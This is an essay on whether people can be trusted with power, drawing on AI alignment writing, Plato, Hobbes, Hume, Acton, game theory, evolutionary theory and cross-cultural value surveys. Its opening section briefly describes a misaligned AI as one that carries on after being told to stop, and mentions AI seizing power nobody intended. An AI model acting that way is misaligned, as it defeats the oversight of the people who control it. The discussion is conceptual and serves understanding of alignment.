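# Are Humans Aligned with One Another? The Evidence on Goodness, Power and Accountability

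## What it means for people to be aligned with one another

The human alignment problem is whether people can trust one another with power, given that their values differ. The name is recent and comes from research on artificial intelligence, but people designing courts, parliaments and audits have long had to take a view on the question.

Most people, on most days, don't rob or kill anyone. This may be because they wish one another well, or because very few of them could do great harm and escape the consequences. Either explanation would lead to the same peaceful behavior, and the difference becomes visible only when someone gains power.

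### From machines to people

In AI research, *aligned* most simply describes a system that does what its designers want. A summary of the report *Existential risk from power-seeking AI* distinguishes misalignment from malfunction, because a misaligned system deliberately does something its designers do not want. For example, a program that understands an order to stop and carries on anyway is misaligned, whereas one that crashes is only faulty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report, later defined the alignment problem as getting the main benefits of superintelligent AI (AI far better than any human expert at almost every mental task) without letting such systems seize power that nobody meant them to have.

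Other writers call an AI aligned only if it serves humanity as a whole, and not just its owner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the best-known version of this idea, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. An AI that perfectly obeys a tyrant is aligned in the narrower sense of doing what its owner wants, but it is a disaster for everyone else.

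Questions about AI alignment lead to questions about people. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller titled an essay "AI alignment with humans... but with which humans?". David Althaus, who studies malevolence and fanaticism as long-term risks, lists Miller among several writers with the same worry. He adds that some people's values might be incompatible with an excellent future even after long reflection, in which case solving AI alignment would not be enough. *Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether it makes any difference if godlike power goes to a machine, a human being, a government or a business.

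The fullest treatment is *An even deeper atheism* (2024), in which Carlsmith applies the standard arguments for distrusting AI to human beings. The "atheism" of the title is a refusal to trust any power outside oneself. He points out that before AI, people lived together by relying on checks and balances, incentives, hard limits on what anyone could do and some shared norms, rather than on a single shared set of values. He still thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than an indifferent machine would.

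The human case matters to writers on AI as evidence. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists several objections to its own argument, including the question of why capable humans aren't all dangerously power-seeking. If people are both clever and kind, cleverness need not bring ruthlessness, but this is much less reassuring if they are kind mainly because they are weak.

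### What the terms mean

People do not all want the same things, so "aligned" needs a looser sense when it applies to them. People are *broadly aligned* if they share enough values, and care enough about others, that each can usually live well alongside the rest, even though some of their values differ. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay illustrates this with population growth. Each of eight billion people has a tenth of the relative power they would have among 800 million, and the additional people all have their own aims, yet it is doubtful that even a selfish person would be better off in the less populated world.

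*Niceness* means the habit of helping others and not harming them, whatever its cause. In this sense, a man who returns a lost purse because a neighbour saw him pick it up is as nice as one who returns it out of kindness.

*Power* is the ability to affect other people against their will with few bad consequences for oneself. By this definition, a strong man has little power over passers-by if a punch would land him in prison, while a clerk who can deliberately lose someone's visa application without getting caught has a lot of power.

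*Accountability* is a person's expectation that they will have to answer for an act to someone who can reward or punish them. Because it depends on what people expect, a broken security camera creates accountability for anyone who thinks it works. Anyone who wants to rule without accountability has to take away other people's means of objecting. Douglas Doane, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Stalin, Hitler and Mao as having done this.

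### Three claims

Optimists start from the claim that most people are nice. This looks close to obvious from how people treat neighbours, colleagues and strangers in the street, but it is less clear how far the claim extends.

A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that people are nice because they lack power. They need others to trade with them, employ them, like them and not call the police on them. Even a dictator who cares about nobody needs soldiers, farmers, engineers and cooks, and if he killed nearly everyone in his territory, he would destroy his own position and probably himself. But this need protects the population as a whole, not any particular million people, whom he can easily do without, as several rulers have shown.

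Even if most people are good with or without power, a few may do catastrophic harm, which is a reason to be wary of any arrangement that gives one person great power. Althaus worries most about ideological fanatics and people with malevolent personalities, because both may see other people's suffering as good, whereas an ordinary selfish person is only indifferent to it. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note for the institute Forethought, Tom Davidson writes that most people want ordinary things such as love, games and friendship. But kindness varies enormously from person to person, he adds, and those willing to seize control of the world are probably worse than average.

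These claims could all be true at once. Almost nobody denies that fear of consequences partly explains why people behave well, so the dispute with the sceptic is over how much it explains. Pessimists seldom point out that if nearly everyone were ruthless underneath, laws and customs would have to be very good at restraining ruthless agents, because the streets are mostly peaceful.

### The cashier and the till

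A cashier has worked in the same shop for ten years and has never stolen from the till. The manager counts the till every night, so we can't tell from her record alone whether she hasn't stolen because she is honest or because she would be caught.

A cashier's till may be full every night because of her *disposition*, meaning what she wants to do, or because of *constraint*, meaning what other people will let her do. She may like her employer, think stealing is wrong, or never have considered it. Or she may know that the nightly count would expose her by morning. Her record alone barely helps to choose between these explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all cashiers would steal if it were safe, and that the nightly count deters 98% of those. If the manager finds a full till every night for a year, he should raise his estimate that she is honest at heart from 50% to about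 50.5%. Now suppose that he had stopped counting, that she knew it, and that 90% of the would-be thieves would have stolen within the year. If an unannounced check at the end of the year found nothing missing, his estimate should rise to about 91%. Her conduct is the same in both cases, but the manager learns much more about her character when she could have stolen without being caught.

The same goes for most of the good behaviour that anyone observes, which takes place in front of witnesses, between people who will meet again, and under laws that the police more or less enforce. Much of it is therefore weak evidence about what people would do without those conditions. It gives equally little support to the cynic's assumption that the cashier is dishonest at heart and the optimist's assumption that she is a saint.

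The two explanations also overlap, because constraints can shape dispositions. A child who leaves the sweets alone for fear of a scolding may grow into an adult who has no wish to take them. Carlsmith, who discusses the same distinction for AI as "motivation control" and "option control", notes that societies use both against crime by teaching children that it is wrong and by making it difficult.

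### Three tests

Carlsmith has a workplace example of his own, and it shows why good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. An employee is deciding whether to hack her company's payment system. She has about an even chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name. Her choice depends on how content she is in her job (call it S), how much she wants the money on those terms (A), how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved (I), how badly she wants to avoid failure and arrest (F), and her chance of success (p). Carlsmith sets this out in words. As a rough formula, she steals if

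p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Let A be 100, I be 40, F be 80 and S be 10. When p is one half, the left side is 30 − 40 = −10, which is less than 10, so she stays at her desk. If p rises to 1, she is certain to succeed. The fear of failure drops out, the left side becomes 60, and she takes the money. Her conscience is the same as before, but it was only strong enough to keep her honest when combined with the threat of the police. To keep her honest alone, it would have to be at least 90.

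The arithmetic suggests three tests of human goodness, in rising order of severity.

*Ordinary life among equals.* For most serious wrongs, p is low, F is high, and S is often decent. A person can pass with a modest conscience, and nearly everybody does most of the time.

A guard whose prisoners cannot complain has power without accountability, as does an official whose files nobody will read. Within that small domain p is close to 1 and F is close to zero, so their conduct depends on what they want and what their conscience forbids. Good behavior in ordinary life is weak evidence of how someone would use such power, for the reason the employee illustrates. Human treatment of animals is suggestive here. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The curious case of pretty good human inner/outer alignment* observed that people are consistently nice to one another but much less so to weaker creatures,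 and cited how few people are vegan. Others in the thread guessed at the share of people who would be reliably kind to beings in their power. One guessed one in a hundred or one in a thousand, and another went as low as one in a billion. None of them offered data, and their guesses differ by a factor of up to ten million, so intuition probably won't settle the question.

If someone had unlimited power over the future, nobody could resist them and their decisions would be permanent. Conscience may restrain such a person less than it restrains a prison guard, because someone with very many ways to reach a goal can usually find one that their conscience allows. Carlsmith makes this point about AI systems, but it also applies to people. Even without cruelty, values that agree in familiar cases can lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues them to the limit. A prison governor who had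 unaccountable power and never abused an inmate might still, as sole ruler of the future, impose on everyone a religion or a theory of happiness that most of them would hate.

A person can fail this last test and still be an excellent neighbour. Carlsmith observes that we do not ask other people to be trustworthy with arbitrary amounts of power, and asks "who among us is worthy of such trust?" Someone might also fail an earlier test and pass this one, by cheating to gain power and then governing kindly. Davidson points out that some people behave badly only as a means to an end, and that a ruler who already has everything has less reason to mistreat anyone.

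### What each kind of evidence can reach

Researchers have studied these questions with very different methods, most of which provide much better evidence on one of the tests than on the others.

| Kind of evidence | What it can reach | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Theory (evolution, game theory) | Why affection, mutual need or fear could each produce niceness | How much of each moves a living person |
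| Surveys | What people say they value, and how far they agree | What they would do when it costs them something |
| Experiments on giving and honesty | Conduct when punishment is unlikely | Large stakes |
| Experiments that hand out power | Unaccountable power in miniature | Power that lasts, or that is worth fighting to keep |
| Natural experiments (real changes in oversight that affect some people and not others) | What accountability does to people in real jobs | People in other jobs and other countries |
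| Population records | How many people do serious harm under present constraints | Those who would do harm if they had the chance |
| Histories of atrocity | What some rulers and followers did with enormous power | What an average person would have done in their place |
| Thought experiments | Unlimited power over the future | Anything firmer than the assumptions that go in |

The table lacks the case that would settle most of the argument, an ordinary person with vast and lasting power, because it hardly ever occurs. Experimenters can give fairly ordinary people only a little power, and only under supervision. Historians can study people who held vast power, but those people had usually fought for it and were far from a random sample. Nobody has ever had unlimited power. Even the most absolute rulers had to worry about losing their thrones and knew that they would die.

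## Why people might be nice: affection, mutual need and fear of punishment

Nobody has ever been wholly beyond the reach of other people, so philosophers have had to imagine such a person. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells Socrates about a shepherd who took a gold ring from a corpse and found that turning it made him invisible. He soon got himself chosen as a messenger to the court of Lydia, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the kingdom.

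Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and argues that both men would steal from the market, enter any house they liked and kill whom they pleased. He takes this as proof that "no one is just of his own will but only from constraint". In his account of how justice began, doing wrong is pleasant, but suffering a wrong hurts more than doing one helps. People too weak to do wrong safely therefore agree to leave one another alone, and they call the agreement justice. Glaucon says a man strong enough to do as he liked would be mad to join them.

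Glaucon doesn't believe this himself and makes the case so that Socrates will refute it. He also sees the problem of the cashier and the till. A just man with a good name collects honours and gifts, so nobody can tell whether he loves justice or the rewards. Glaucon therefore imagines giving him a lifelong reputation for wickedness, to see if he stays just anyway. A fair test of disposition has to remove both the penalty for doing wrong, as the ring does, and the reward for doing right, as the false reputation does.

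The story is weak evidence, though, because Glaucon assumes that the just man would give in. His only support is that everyone would privately think a man a fool for not using such a ring, whatever they said in public.

Plato's Socrates replies that justice is a kind of mental health, in which reason, spirit (the part of a person that cares about honour) and appetite each do their proper work. He concludes that a thief with a magic ring damages himself, so the soul ought to do justice with or without the ring. This is a claim about what is good for people, while Glaucon's was about what they would do, so both could be right if few people have such well-ordered souls.

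In 1963 the philosopher David Sachs pointed out a further gap: someone with a perfectly harmonious soul might still cheat his neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic* suggests reading Socrates here as making a bold empirical guess, which would take many psychologists to check. The entry also describes two ways to close the gap. Knowledge of the good might move people to act justly, or a careful upbringing might fix good motives so deeply that they survive any change of circumstances.

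### Rough equality, and life without it

Two thousand years later, at the end of the English Civil War, Hobbes started his argument in *Leviathan* from how easily people can kill one another. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger, so nobody is strong enough to safely ignore everyone else.

Equals can still become enemies if they want the same field and each has a fair hope of winning it. Each knows the other is an enemy, so the safest course for both is to strike first. Hobbes thought only a power strong enough to frighten everybody could end this, because a promise binds people only through "fear of some evil consequence" if they break it.

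Hobbes's argument needs only a few people who enjoy conquest, despite his reputation as a cynic about human nature. If others can't tell who these few are, even people content to live within modest bounds have to arm themselves. He mentions the man who locks his chests against his own children and servants, and adds that neither he nor this man is accusing human nature. So violence without law is weak evidence of bad character, which is the reverse of the cashier's problem.

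The trouble with Hobbes's remedy is that the ruler frightens everyone else but has much less to fear himself. Hobbes's own premise implies that the subjects have some protection, since a king is vulnerable while he sleeps and they can act together against him. But their numbers won't help them if they are unable to act together.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures living among human beings but too weak in body and mind to resist them or make them feel their resentment. He argues that people would owe these creatures gentle treatment out of humanity, but not justice, and that the creatures would own things only by permission. Hume saw justice as a set of rules useful to people who are moderately selfish, have to share moderately scarce goods and can hurt one another. In *Hume on Resentment* (1980), Baier notes that Hume added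 the last condition, a rough equality of power, to the two in his earlier *Treatise*, and describes it as a modified version of Hobbes.

Hume was more hopeful than Glaucon about how people would behave without fear of punishment. He believed that almost everyone prefers other people's happiness to their misery when nothing else is at stake, a preference he called humanity. The strong might therefore stop respecting the property of the weak and still be kind to them. But his own examples are discouraging. People's power over animals is already limited only by kindness, and he wrote that Europeans, tempted by their superiority over the people they called Indians, had thrown off the restraints of justice and even of humanity.

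*Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (Zagorac, 2015) explains why humanity, in Hume's sense of a feeling for others, protects the weak so badly. People can have this feeling for any creature that suffers, but they mostly act on it for family and friends. Hume gives no grounds for calling people vicious if they help nobody outside that circle. Protection also tends to be most needed where the fewest people are able or willing to give it.

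### Acton's letter

The *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* of April 1887 records an argument about how historians should judge popes. Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, had reviewed Mandell Creighton's history of the papacy and found it far too lenient toward the medieval popes who built the Inquisition. Creighton held that people in authority deserved special consideration. Acton replied that any presumption should be against the powerful and should grow with their power, because historians have to make up for the courts that never tried them. He then wrote the famous line, "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

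In context, this is advice to historians about the burden of proof. Acton's examples include reports that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered the destruction of a Scottish clan. In his next sentence, he says that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence without authority, and that authority makes them worse.

Acton claims here both that the people who rise to power are worse to begin with and that power corrupts whoever holds it. Choosing a ruler by lottery would remove the first problem, since the winner would usually be as decent as the average citizen, but if power corrupts, the winner would still get worse in office. Acton's kings and popes were not chosen at random, so later evidence is needed to separate the two effects.

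Creighton conceded a good deal, but his answer helps explain what restrains rulers. He wrote that men in power act for the forces behind them. Their morality is almost always lower than that of ordinary people, he thought, but there is usually a point below which they cannot sink without being punished. He also suspected that tolerance is usually what people settle for when no party can crush the others, rather than a virtue. He was not quite sure how some of his fellow liberals would treat him if they had a majority.

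### When threats stop working

Game theorists can state Creighton's suspicion exactly. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both cheat, each gets P, the payoff from conflict. If only one cheats, the cheater gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S. The payoffs are ranked T > R > P > S. (These letters are unrelated to the ones in the earlier formula about the employee.) If the players meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. If they keep meeting, each can threaten to answer a single betrayal by cheating forever.

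Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the value a player puts on a unit of payoff in the next round compared with one now. It is lower if the player is impatient or if the relationship may soon end. Against someone who makes this threat, a player who always cooperates gets R in every round, which is worth

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

A player who cheats gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth

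T + dP/(1 − d)

Cooperation pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − dT + dP, and therefore

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, cooperation requires d to be at least 0.5. If the only reason to discount the future is that the relationship may end, it has to last at least two rounds on average.

Now suppose that one player grows strong enough to win most fights, so that conflict gives her 2.8 instead of 1. She will cooperate only if d is at least 2/2.2, or about 0.91, which means a relationship of about 11 rounds. Once conflict gives her 3, as much as cooperation does, d would have to be 1, which is impossible for a player who discounts the future at all. Her partner can still retaliate, but that no longer leaves her worse off than cooperating would. A milder threat would not help him, because permanent conflict is the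 worst he can do to her in this game.

The weaker player now has more reason to cooperate. If conflict gives him only 0.2, he will cooperate as long as d is at least 0.42. An observer would see the weak man become more considerate and the strong woman less so, although neither one's character has changed.

So far both players have been entirely selfish. Suppose instead that the strong player cares somewhat about the weak one, and values each unit of his payoff at a quarter of a unit of her own. If S is 0, cheating him is still worth 5 to her, but mutual cooperation is now worth 3.75.

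| Strong player's payoff from conflict | Weak player's payoff from conflict | Lowest d at which she cooperates if selfish | Lowest d if she gives his payoff a quarter of the weight of hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.2 | None | 0.64 |
| 3.7 | 0.2 | None | None |

If she is moderately kind, she stays honest well beyond the point where the threat of retaliation alone would stop deterring her, but with enough power she still cheats. If she gave his payoff at least two-thirds as much weight as her own, she would have no reason to cheat him even if he could never retaliate. These numbers are invented. For real people, the important question is how much weight they give to others when nothing forces them to.

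### Why the kindness might be real

Evolution could have made people care about others for their own sake. The simplest case is *kin selection*. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that natural selection can favour a gene for helping relatives if rb > c, where c is the harm to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the harm. For first cousins r is one eighth, so it has to be more than eight times the harm. Parents don't need the threat of punishment to love their children, and even Hobbes made an exception for small families when he described people who live without government. But r is close to zero between strangers. Kin selection would lead us to expect a dictator to love his daughter and promote his cousin, but it gives us little reason to expect him to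 care about his other subjects.

Robert Trivers proposed *reciprocal altruism* in 1971 to explain help between unrelated people. Making a sacrifice for someone can leave the helper better off if that person later returns the favour, and Trivers argued that liking, gratitude, guilt and indignation evolved to keep such exchanges going. This resembles the repeated game, but people can still have these feelings when they no longer benefit from them. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and people who use contraception still have it. Similarly, someone who inherited a capacity for guilt from ancestors who needed it may feel guilty about a theft that nobody could discover.

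Trivers expected selection to also favour people who cheat when a partner won't find out or can't respond, so guilt may be sensitive to the chance of getting caught. His theory therefore leaves open how kind people would remain after a large gain in power.

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber gave more reason for optimism in 2013. They start from *partner choice*, meaning that people can often decide whom to work with. Those who take too much lose their partners to fairer rivals, so a reputation for fairness is valuable. The easiest way to get one may be to care about fairness sincerely, because someone who only pretends to care must judge correctly every time whether anyone is watching. A trader who cheats only when he thinks he is safe, and is wrong one time in fifty, has a 64% chance of being caught at least once in fifty attempts. An honest trader doesn't run this risk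 or have to think about it.

This explains why real care could spread among people who can walk away from one another. It applies less well to someone who owns the only boat on an island, because the fishermen have to work with him whether he is fair or not. Over many generations, selection would do little to keep such owners fair. A single owner who grew up as an ordinary fisherman might still keep his conscience for life, but he might also come to sincerely believe that owning the boat fairly entitles him to most of the fish.

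### Coalitions against bullies

Apes are often despotic, and so are most settled farming societies, but nomadic foragers who store little food tend to be highly egalitarian. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Boehm argued that these foragers keep themselves equal by combining against anyone who gets bossy. They show disapproval, ridicule him and disobey him, and in extreme cases they exile or kill him. Notes on his argument from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville describe the underlying rule as dominating others if possible, but above all avoiding being dominated.

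If Boehm is right, foragers live much as Hobbes's weak men would if they formed a permanent alliance. On this view, hating the idea of having a master is enough to keep them allied, even if they don't love their neighbours. Anyone the alliance couldn't restrain would probably try to become a master.

Others have explained equality among foragers by their way of life, arguing that a bully has no way to control people if nobody can hoard food and anyone can leave. Boehm answered that egalitarian behaviour occurs in very different social and ecological settings. Recent foragers may also be a poor guide to ancient ones. Some fishing peoples on the Pacific coast of North America lived off wild food and still had hereditary nobles and slaves. Even where the alliance works, the person it turns against has no protection from it, so Boehm's account moves the problem of unaccountable power from the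 bully to the group.

The primatologist Richard Wrangham suggested that killing bullies changed human nature. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) he distinguishes *reactive aggression*, the hot-tempered response to a threat or an insult, from *planned aggression*, which aims at some goal. Compared with chimpanzees, people seldom lash out at those around them. Wrangham thinks this is because groups of men killed their most domineering members for thousands of generations, which left a gentler species. But the killers had to plan together and strike when the victim could not fight back, so people remained very good at planned violence.

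The distinction matters here because a ruler can order a massacre without losing his temper. Even if people kept the peace in the street purely out of good temper and not fear of the police, we could infer little from this about how they would use an army.

Wrangham's history is hard to check because executions leave few archaeological traces, so nobody knows whether they were common enough to have this effect. Gentle people may instead have had more children because others preferred them as mates and partners, which would fit better with sincere kindness. The two kinds of aggression also overlap, since a man can plan his revenge for months and be furious throughout. Finally, people can be good at planned violence without wanting to use it.

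### What an unpunishable person would do

The accounts lead to different expectations about how someone would behave if nobody could punish, reward or refuse them, and they knew it. Each account would be hard to defend if certain evidence turned up.

| Account | What the person would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucon's story; the repeated game with selfish players | Wrong others whenever it is profitable | Many people who refrain when they are safe and unseen |
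| Socrates' reply | Behave as before, if well brought up | Well-brought-up people who turn to crime once it is safe |
| Hobbes | Stop attacking out of fear, but still attack for gain or glory | Secure rulers who are as quick to strike first as threatened ones |
| Hume | Ignore the rights of the weak, but stay kind when it costs little | Cruelty that brings no benefit, or respect for rights at great cost |
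| Acton, on corruption | Get worse as power grows | Randomly chosen people who do not get worse with power |
| Kin selection | Look after relatives | Rulers who treat relatives no better than strangers |
| Reciprocal altruism | Keep some kindness, but less of it as detection becomes unlikely | Conduct that does not vary with the chance of detection |
| Partner choice | Stay fair from conscience, perhaps with a growing idea of their own share | Fair people who turn unfair as soon as their partners cannot leave |
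| Boehm | Try to dominate others | Many people who pass up safe chances to dominate |
| Wrangham | Rarely lash out, but plan harm when it is useful | Powerful people whose violence is mostly hot-tempered |

No single observation can test all of these. If a woman finds a wallet where nobody could see her take it, and she posts it back to its owner with the cash inside, her honesty is evidence against Glaucon's view. Acton could accept the story without changing his mind, because his claim is about what power does to people.

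## Surveys of what people value

The simplest way to learn what people want is to ask them. Their answers show how far people agree on what is worth wanting, though not what they would do with Glaucon's ring. If most people admired domination and thought kindness was foolish, there would be little point in asking whether they live up to their values.

### Kindness at the top, power at the bottom

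Much of the research uses a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. It lists 56 or 57 values, such as "honest", "wealth" and "a world at peace", and respondents rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their lives. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). Forty-five of the values have nearly the same meaning across cultures. Schwartz groups these into ten types and averages the ratings within each type.

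In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Bardi reported average value ratings for adults in 13 countries, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and about 19,000 students in 54. They adjusted the ratings because people in some countries rate every value higher.

| Type of value | What it covers | Adults | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one often meets | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
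| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and nature | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | Restraint, politeness, obedience | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
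| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | Status, wealth, control over people | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Schwartz and Bardi then correlated each country's ten ratings with the average for all the other countries. A correlation of 1 would mean the two patterns matched perfectly. The median was 0.92 for adults, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Chile had the lowest adult figure, at 0.80. Some samples were narrow, though. The Chinese adults were factory workers in Shanghai, and the South Africans were white workers in a single town.

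Agreement was weaker in black African countries, where teachers and students put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The lowest correlation was 0.57, for Ugandan students. Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that obedience matters more in the large households where the African respondents grew up, which averaged more than ten people. Some of the data from these places were poor, because respondents did not clearly distinguish several of the value types.

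Their explanation for the general ranking is that groups fall apart unless members treat those close to them well. Parents and teachers therefore instil helpfulness and honesty early, so that children will behave without threats. Groups discourage the pursuit of power because it often involves harming or exploiting others. If this is right, the ranking partly reflects what we want *other people* to value. The teaching would have to take effect early, since *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* found that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries already had much the same ranking as adults.

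It is only somewhat encouraging that power comes last. Its average rating is still well above "not important", and we can learn little from an average about the few people who would put power first. People can also want power without valuing it for its own sake. A reformer who wants to abolish poverty might give "authority" a low rating and still try hard to get it.

### How much depends on the country

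A country's average can hide large differences among its citizens. Schwartz returned to the question with Ronald Fischer in *Whence differences in value priorities?* (2011), using three datasets that each measured values differently. The datasets covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more agreement than disagreement between countries on which values matter most, and concluded that culture does not determine values as strongly as some researchers had claimed.

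The usual measure of how much countries differ is the share of *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, that lies between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate helpfulness at 5.0 on average in one country and 4.6 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. Each country's average is 0.2 away from the overall mean of 4.8, so the variance between countries is 0.2², or 0.04. The variance within them is 1. Country therefore explains 0.04/1.04, or about 4%, of the total variance.

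*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) summarizes earlier research that puts the real figure between 2% and 12% on average. At 4%, if we picked one person at random from each of my two imaginary countries, the person from the "more helpful" country would give the higher rating only about 61% of the time. At 12%, it would be about 70%. So a person's nationality is a poor guide to what they value.

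Other surveys have found similar results. Falk (2016) describes a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries on preferences such as altruism, trust and willingness to take risks. These preferences differed substantially between countries, but even more between people in the same country.

This figure is the share of disagreement that nationality explains, and it can be small even when people disagree strongly. If two neighbouring countries were each split evenly between the same two hostile sects, their averages would be identical and nationality would explain none of the hostility. For the human alignment problem, it hardly matters whether the person whose values threaten mine lives abroad or next door. Better evidence for broad alignment comes from a separate finding by Fischer and Schwartz that people everywhere rated values related to autonomy, competence and relationships with others highly,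 and mostly agreed on those ratings.

This agreement between countries may also be recent. Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, schools and the internet have made countries more alike while making the people within each country more varied. She doubts that Fischer and Schwartz would have found the same ratio a few decades earlier.

How much countries differ also depends on the topic. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) compared 243 survey questions on many parts of life, using data from 88 countries. Countries differed most on religion, sexuality, social ties and trust, and beliefs about outsiders, and less on economic values and the qualities that parents want in children. This weakens the argument that shared values would make a powerful ruler safe, because rulers have often tried to control religion, sex and the treatment of outsiders.

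### Everyone approves of cooperation, but with whom?

Questionnaires mostly reach people who can read and who live in modern states, but anthropologists have written about many people outside this group. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property.

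The researchers found 962 judgments, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was dominant and unafraid of others. The researchers did not find all seven morals in every society, which could mean that some were absent or that nobody had written them down. But they found most of the morals in most societies, and no region of the world lacked them.

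Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the work in 2024, in *Moral Universals*. They built a dictionary of words associated with each of the seven morals and had a computer count these words in ethnographic writing on another 196 societies, for a total of 256. The results matched the earlier human coding well enough for the researchers to trust them. Most of the morals again appeared in most societies, with small differences by region and by how people got their food. Counting words is cruder than having people read the text, because it can show that a passage about ethics mentions loyalty but can't easily show whom people owe that loyalty to.

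Almost everyone thinks it is good to help one's family, but societies differ on who counts as family and what they are owed. In some matrilineal societies, a man owes more to his sister's children than to his own. In other societies, a cousin on the father's side is close kin and a cousin on the mother's side is hardly a relative. Two people can also agree on all seven morals but rank them differently. When an official gives a job to an unqualified nephew, one neighbour may praise his loyalty to his family while another calls him corrupt.

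The seven morals also have little to do with strangers. Raiders who burn other people's villages could still follow most of them by being brave, obeying their chief, sharing the loot fairly and never stealing from one another. Schwartz's survey separates benevolence, which is concern for people one often meets, from universalism, which is concern for everyone. The average rating for benevolence was higher in all three groups. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that groups need universalism less when most dealings are with family and friends, and may even see it as a threat to solidarity in a conflict. American students rated benevolence slightly above the world average for students, but universalism 1.7 standard deviations below it.

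People who share a value can still act on it differently. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported equality between men and women less. In Turkey, people who cared more about equality in general were slightly less likely to favour gender equality. In their first study, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people at universities in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which a value would matter. The actions that came to mind differed between the countries in several ways. In a second study, of 677 people, participants could usually still tell which value an action from another country was meant to express. So at least some of these differences are in what a value brings to mind, and people can understand one another despite them. The Turkish result is harder to explain this way, because people can understand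 what gender equality means and still reject it.

### Whom to save, and whom to punish forever

The largest collection of moral disagreements comes from an online game. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked players what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when every option would kill someone. Players might have to choose between two old women and one boy, or between a pedestrian crossing against the light and a passenger in the car. The game collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

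Players around the world tended to prefer saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and players there had a much weaker preference for saving the young. The Southern cluster, mainly Latin America and countries with French influence, had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women over men. The clusters mostly differed in how strongly players preferred something, and much less often in what they preferred.

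Both the agreement and the disagreement come from an unusual group. Anyone could play, but the players were mostly young, educated men with internet access. The game also forced them to choose, with no option to treat people equally. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered that option, for example between men and women, most people chose it, they reported in a 2020 reply. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore come from the game's design. People can also accept different rules for cars in different countries, as they already do for speed limits.

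It would be much harder to compromise over a wish to make people suffer. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and his co-authors report on a survey of 1,084 people. To count as supporting eternal punishment, a respondent had to do all of the following:

- agree that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever;
- choose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain;
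- say that at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

The share of respondents who met all three criteria was 11% to 14% in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people.

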